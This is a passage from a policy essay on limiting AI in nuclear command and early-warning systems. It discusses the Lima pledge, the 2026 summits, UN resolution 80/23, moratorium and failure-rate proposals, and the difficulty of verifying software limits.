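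In January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and soon began making nuclear threats. That experience gives governments less reason to spend effort on another joint statement, though it doesn't show that such statements are useless.

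The five members should be able to agree on a joint AI statement that goes as far as the Lima text, because each has already said something similar. The obstacle is probably political. Their most recent known meeting was in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, and the governments did not publicise it. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reported it, citing anonymous diplomats, and found that none of the five had described what they discussed or achieved.

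France, which holds the chair, had announced in April that its priorities included reducing strategic risks, halting the production of nuclear explosive material and bringing the treaty banning nuclear tests into force. AI was not on the list, although it could come up under strategic risks. During the week of the meeting, a US official publicly repeated an accusation that China had carried out a secret nuclear test in 2020. Several diplomats called his presentation "confrontational". Officials are unlikely to spend their few meetings defining "critical to informing" while they disagree about whether China has broken the test ban.

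The format adds to the difficulty because the five meet infrequently and never at the level of heads of state, which many experts consider inadequate. The Lima statement, by contrast, came from two presidents who could agree on the wording directly.

### The Shenzhen meetings of November 2026

Trump and Xi may have extended the pledge beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The evidence comes mainly from Bessent, who described their understanding on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". ("SI" is the administration's term for AI.) He also said the leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes.

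Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, but launching one would be a major military action. His version also covers conventional attacks, which the Lima statement does not. But "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who watches an AI system choose a target might count as involved without deciding anything.

The Chinese account is much less specific. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, Xi wants the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The part about Trump mentions cooperation on superintelligence. The report does not mention military decisions.

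Xi's phrase was not new either. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) had already reported it from his visit to Washington in September, when the two sides also agreed on the AI incident channel. Xi may well have said more in private, but his published words don't confirm the military commitment that Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement remains the firmer text because both governments published the same commitment.

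Trump and Xi also met President Putin that day, and the three issued a short declaration. The nuclear paragraph in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has two sentences. In the first, the leaders repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces this statement to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. In the second, the leaders promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

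The declaration does not mention AI or human control. Lotz (2026) notes in *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* that it also lacks arms reductions and a timetable for negotiations. The three countries could still use the promised dialogue to negotiate a pledge, and it would bring Russia into a discussion that Washington and Beijing have so far held without it. Britain and France, which helped write the broader 2022 wording, would not take part. If the three did take up AI, they would probably start from the Lima text, which two of them have already accepted.

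### A promise not to do what nobody plans

Critics of the pledge object that it forbids only what no government intends to do. The Pentagon's reaction in 2021 supports them, since officials accepted the sentence partly because they couldn't imagine wanting to break it. Such a promise doesn't change budgets or remove any software. It may do some harm if governments cite it when asked about the AI in their warning systems.

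Supporters reply that the pledge is worth securing while it still requires little of governments. McGuire notes that officials found the question strange in 2021, but that people in government now think about the risk daily. A government that had already built an automatic launch system would find the pledge much harder to make.

Perimeter and North Korea's 2022 law also suggest that some states have planned for automated launch. McGuire himself thinks an automated system might make sense for Russia, whose leaders have less confidence than America's that their forces would carry out a launch order. A pledge would therefore matter most from the states with the strongest reasons to automate, but those states are also the most likely to refuse, or to choose wording that lets them keep what they have.

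The pledge seems to have had some effect on how American officials talk about their policy. In early 2026, during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models, a Pentagon spokesperson said that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons. Five years earlier, the department had seen little need to say so. Officials could still break a promise they keep repeating, but they would have to explain the change to Congress and to allies who have made the same promise.

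The supporters' reply is convincing for the launch decision, but much weaker for the dangers AI is more likely to cause soon, such as a false warning or a recommendation that leaders trust too much. The Lima wording doesn't cover these dangers, and the 2022 wording covers them only through terms its signatories haven't yet defined. Vaddi says much of the discussion outside government is now about turning the shared statements into something concrete. To do that, each country would need to understand how the others are putting AI into their militaries, which he calls "a well-kept secret".

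## The case for stricter limits, and whether they could be agreed and checked

People who want stricter limits start from the possibility that a president who receives a false warning through software could keep every promise in the Lima statement and still start a nuclear war by mistake. Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that keeping AI away from the launch decision does little to prevent this, because errors can spread through a warning network unnoticed or faster than anyone can supervise.

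People can also make the opposite mistake, distrusting sound software and hesitating when the warning is real. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Alice Saltini (2023) describes signs of both problems in tabletop exercises with experts from the P5 countries. Many participants set the AI tools aside and used older systems, while younger ones tended to trust the AI. She also concluded that leaders are more likely to accept an AI's advice when it matches what they already believe. These are impressions from exercises rather than measurements, but they suggest that how well a human check works depends a lot on the person doing it.

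Officers have always depended on instruments that filter what they see, but older warning software followed fixed rules, so engineers could trace an error to the rule that caused it. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a large neural network. An officer who doubts the network's output may have no way to find out how it was reached, and would have little time to try in a crisis. Williams, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, doubts that human control means much once AI has shortened decision times so much that people need AI to keep up.

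### A moratorium on the riskiest models

In a November 2023 study for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, Saltini proposed that the P5 stop putting large language models and other large general-purpose models into the parts of NC3 where a mistake would do the most harm. The US State Department funded the study.

The moratorium would rest on a scoring system. One part of the score would describe the model, including how well people can explain its outputs, how often it confidently makes things up, and how easily an attacker could tamper with it. The other part would describe the model's job and how much it does without supervision. Saltini rates equipment monitoring as low impact, sensor data analysis as moderate, suggesting a course of action in a crisis as high, and autonomous retaliation as very high. She left governments to work out the actual scores, and therefore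 the line between allowed and forbidden.

The software in the earlier example falls on both sides of that line, because it scores radar tracks and then recommends a response. A moratorium that covered only high-impact jobs would forbid it from recommending a response but allow it to score tracks, even though a false alarm would begin with the scoring. Saltini herself warns that an unreliable vision model would be very risky in satellite image analysis, so a sensible rule would have to consider the model and its job together.

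The moratorium would last until the models were "entirely interpretable" and their technical risks were solved. Governments could argue indefinitely about whether those conditions had been met, so the moratorium might amount to a permanent ban. Agreeing to it would be easiest before anyone depends on such models.

### Safeguards, bans and rules of conduct

Shanahan does not want to halt the adoption of AI, but he asks military and intelligence leaders to study every system that could influence a nuclear decision, including conventional sensors and intelligence networks. He also wants red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, and ways for people to step in quickly when software behaves unexpectedly. If the studies show that the combined effects are too dangerous, he would accept outright bans.

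Shanahan is particularly worried about AI agents, which can carry out tasks across several networks without supervision. He expects it to be much harder to enforce limits on an agent than to give it a task. In September 2026, he said that developments over the previous year had made the risks worse. A government could order most of his safeguards without consulting anyone abroad, but for the same reason they would give a rival little assurance.

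In a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) look for limits that states might accept together. One option is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. It resembles the ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms in the CNAS report, but it might have to cover every autonomous craft able to carry either conventional or nuclear arms, because a state could otherwise evade it by calling its drones conventional. The wider ban would require a large sacrifice from militaries, which are investing heavily in conventional drones. Neither version would cover the radar software.

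Su and colleagues think blanket prohibitions are unlikely because states hope to gain an advantage from AI. They suggest limiting behaviour instead, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and a 1989 Soviet–American agreement on dangerous military activities. The 1989 agreement is an unusually close precedent because it included restraint on harmful interference with the other side's command and control networks.

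New rules of this kind could cover the use of AI to find nuclear forces. Su and colleagues cite Australian, British and American tests of AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines, and a Chinese radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors, that photographed the US naval base at Norfolk, Virginia. Rules about how close such systems may come to submarines would ease the fear of losing a submarine force in a first strike.

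### The General Assembly resolution

In October 2025 Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico brought the subject to the United Nations. In the resulting resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, for as long as nuclear weapons exist. It also urges the nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

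The resolution goes further than the Lima statement because it covers the systems as well as the decision. Giving a president radar scores from software that nobody oversees would violate it. But the resolution is not legally binding, and it defines neither control nor oversight. Reporting on safeguards is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security", so each state decides what to reveal.

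The draft passed the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

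In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered in committee on behalf of all three Western governments, France objected that the text does not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. France also repeated the three countries' 2022 pledge on human control almost word for word, so they were not objecting to human control itself. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that Russia thought the Assembly should not debate the matter until the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored risks outside NC3.

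Mennesson and Harjani infer from the opposition that even a non-binding text can create expectations, and that the nuclear powers wanted to guard against this. They value the resolution mainly for keeping the discussion going. The resolution placed the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. A companion resolution on military AI in general authorised a three-day meeting of states in 2026.

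### A tolerable probability of failure

Saltini and Pan would regulate results and let each state choose its own design. They base this approach on safety regulation for civilian nuclear reactors. American regulators at first prescribed particular safety features, then later added targets for how often accidents may happen. In 1986 they set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates the approach with a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet by any mechanism the designer chooses.

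For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest that states agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below, for example, 1 in 10,000,000 per year. The radar software would then be acceptable if the whole system around it stayed under that limit. A system could exceed the limit even if it had a human in the loop or used no AI.

Testing alone could not establish such a low rate. Suppose that a system has a probability *p* of causing an accidental launch in any year, and that each year is independent of the others. The probability of *n* years without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough failure-free years that a system failing at rate *p* would have had no more than a 5% chance of such a clean record:

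(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), which is about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

Demonstrating a failure rate below one in ten million per year would take about 30 million failure-free system-years. Nine nuclear-armed states, each running one system, would need more than three million years to accumulate that. Together they have roughly 500 country-years without a known accidental nuclear launch. By the same formula, that record supports only an upper bound of about 0.6% per country per year, and even this estimate assumes that the command systems of 1960 and today are the same.

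Engineers analyze rare accidents by breaking them into steps that fail more often. Saltini and Pan propose an event tree, a diagram of how one fault could lead to the next. Theirs begins with an AI system generating false threat data. Backup systems may correct the error, or officers may catch it by checking the original sensor readings. If both fail, the false data influences a recommendation to strike. The rates below are invented, but they show how the method could reach the proposed limit.

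| Step | Assumed rate | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software raises a serious false alarm | 1 in 10 per year | 30 system-years |
| Independent sensors fail to contradict it | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 trials |
| Officers pass it on as real | 1 in 100 | 300 trials |
| The president orders a strike because of it | 1 in 10 | 30 trials |

The four rates multiply to 1 in 10 million per year, and testing them separately takes thousands of trials instead of millions of years of observation. The multiplication is valid only if each rate is for cases where the earlier safeguards have already failed. If the officers rely on an AI summary of the same bad data, they might pass on almost every false alarm that reaches them. The third rate would then rise from 1 in 100 to nearly 1, and the overall risk to about 1 in 100,000 per year. The system could exceed the limit a hundredfold even if every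 component had passed its own test.

The last step is the hardest to measure, since no exercise can reproduce a president's belief that missiles are coming. Simulated attacks have a similar weakness, because even if a computer ran 30 million of them, they would reflect their designers' guesses about a war that has never happened.

Other evidence could fill some of the gap. A military could run new software alongside the old for years without using its output in any decision, and compare how the two handle real missile tests and space launches. It could investigate near misses as well as failures. It could also keep one warning channel free of AI, so that a single fault could not corrupt every channel. Participants in Saltini's exercises wanted separate warning systems for this reason. Such evidence could show that a new system is probably safer than the old one, which is a more realistic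 aim than proving a rate of one in ten million.

Saltini and Pan accept that reliable numbers may be impossible to produce, and that human and organisational failures are especially hard to quantify. They still want governments to try, because the attempt would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That is a reasonable argument for doing the analysis, but it only weakly supports setting a treaty limit.

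### Why nuclear-armed governments hold back

If AI can make warnings more accurate and give officers more time to check them, a moratorium could leave the risk of accidental war higher than necessary. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* makes a related case for using language models to study how a conflict might escalate, since nuclear planners have to anticipate an adversary's response in situations with almost no precedent. These benefits are a serious objection to banning whole classes of models, but a weaker one to the UN resolution, which requires oversight of AI in nuclear command and does not forbid its use.

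Secrecy about nuclear systems is partly a safety measure, because an enemy who knew how a warning system worked would also know how to deceive it or cut it off. Pakistan argued at the UN that the resolution overlooked differences in how states manage their nuclear command systems and what they disclose about them. A country with a small arsenal may have particular reason to worry about disclosure, because it has fewer weapons to spare if an enemy uses the information to find them.

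Governments also want freedom to adapt. Britain's position on autonomous weapons in general is that human involvement should vary with the weapon and the setting. When the United States opposed the companion resolution, it warned against "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. From the American point of view, rules written now could restrict uses that nobody has thought of yet, while a less scrupulous rival ignored the rules.

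In its 2024 comments to the UN, according to the Arms Control Association, Russia opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear definition in international law. It raised the same objection to "forms and degree of human involvement" and to technical terms including "reliability" and "explainability". Russia still called human control an important constraint and said the human decision-maker is responsible for any use of force.

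This objection has some merit. A government that signed an undefined promise could be accused of breaking it, with no way to settle the dispute, and the word "critical" in the 2022 pledge already creates this problem. But treaties usually define their own terms, so the lack of a definition is a reason to negotiate one. Su and colleagues note that Russia has also called talks on AI governance frameworks premature because states lack a common understanding. The objection can never be met if Russia won't negotiate until definitions exist and states can't agree on definitions without negotiating.

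According to Su and colleagues, officials from some governments without nuclear weapons had a different objection to the language of human control, which they feared might legitimise a human decision to use the weapons. The United States was seeking wide support for a 2023 declaration on military AI, so it dropped a sentence on human control in response to their doubts.

### Checking software without exposing it

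Voluntary measures and a pledge of human control can work without verification. But a moratorium or a numerical limit would require a state to give up something it may find useful, so it would want to know that its rivals had given it up too.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why this is so difficult in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An inspection has to reveal enough to expose cheating before the cheat gains much from it, but whatever an inspector learns may also help the other side plan an attack. If the least intrusive inspection that could catch a cheat reveals more than the inspected state can safely allow, the two sides cannot reach a deal, even when both would prefer a limit to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in interwar rivalries, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

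Inspectors can sometimes verify limits on missiles without learning how to defeat them. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, for example, they could watch the exits of a missile factory. But an inspector might need the software, its data and a map of the network to confirm that no forbidden AI model feeds a nuclear warning display. The same material would show which sensors are weak, what false signals might fool them and which links an attacker should cut.

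The inspector would also learn only what was running that day. A government could install a different model after the visit, perhaps within minutes, whereas rebuilding a missile force takes months or years and leaves traces. Frequent visits or permanent monitoring would help, but they would expose even more about the system. Software therefore tends to need more inspection than missiles do, even though states can tolerate less of it.

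Cryptography offers limited help with verification. A state could give its rival a digital fingerprint of an approved program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could later use it to check that the program had not changed, without reading the software. They would still have to trust that officers used this program and that there was no second system.

A limit on the probability of failure would also be hard to verify. Saltini and Pan present it as more practical than rigid prohibitions, which they consider exceedingly difficult to verify. But a rival could check the claimed figure only by seeing the event tree and test results behind it, and a government would be very reluctant to share a list of the ways its nuclear command system can fail.

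Herbert Lin points out that vulnerable silos give a country a reason to act on an early signal, which suggests trying to limit the consequences of bad software instead. A limit on silos would reduce the danger from a false warning, and it could be checked by counting silos from satellites, without inspecting any code. But it would be a far larger concession than a rule about AI. China has been building hundreds of new silos, and the United States plans to replace the missiles in its own. Su and colleagues also think states are becoming more committed to plans for launching on warning or under attack.

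Less ambitious remedies would not require states to open their command centres to inspection. States could develop common tests on unclassified models, then apply them privately to their own systems. This is safer than the central laboratory Saltini suggests, where the P5 would test their AI applications together, because participants searching for weaknesses together would learn how to attack each other's systems. Common tests would give rivals a shared idea of good practice but would not prove that anyone followed it.

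Rules about how drones behave around foreign forces are easier to check, but they don't cover the software inside command centres. Fail-safe reviews do, since they have independent experts periodically examine a country's nuclear systems for ways they could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct one that takes account of AI, because earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that testing can validate them. Each government could give its own reviewers access that it would never give a foreign inspector. Rivals would have to take the findings on trust, but a country that found and fixed a fault in its own warning system would make accidental war less likely even if rivals doubted the findings.
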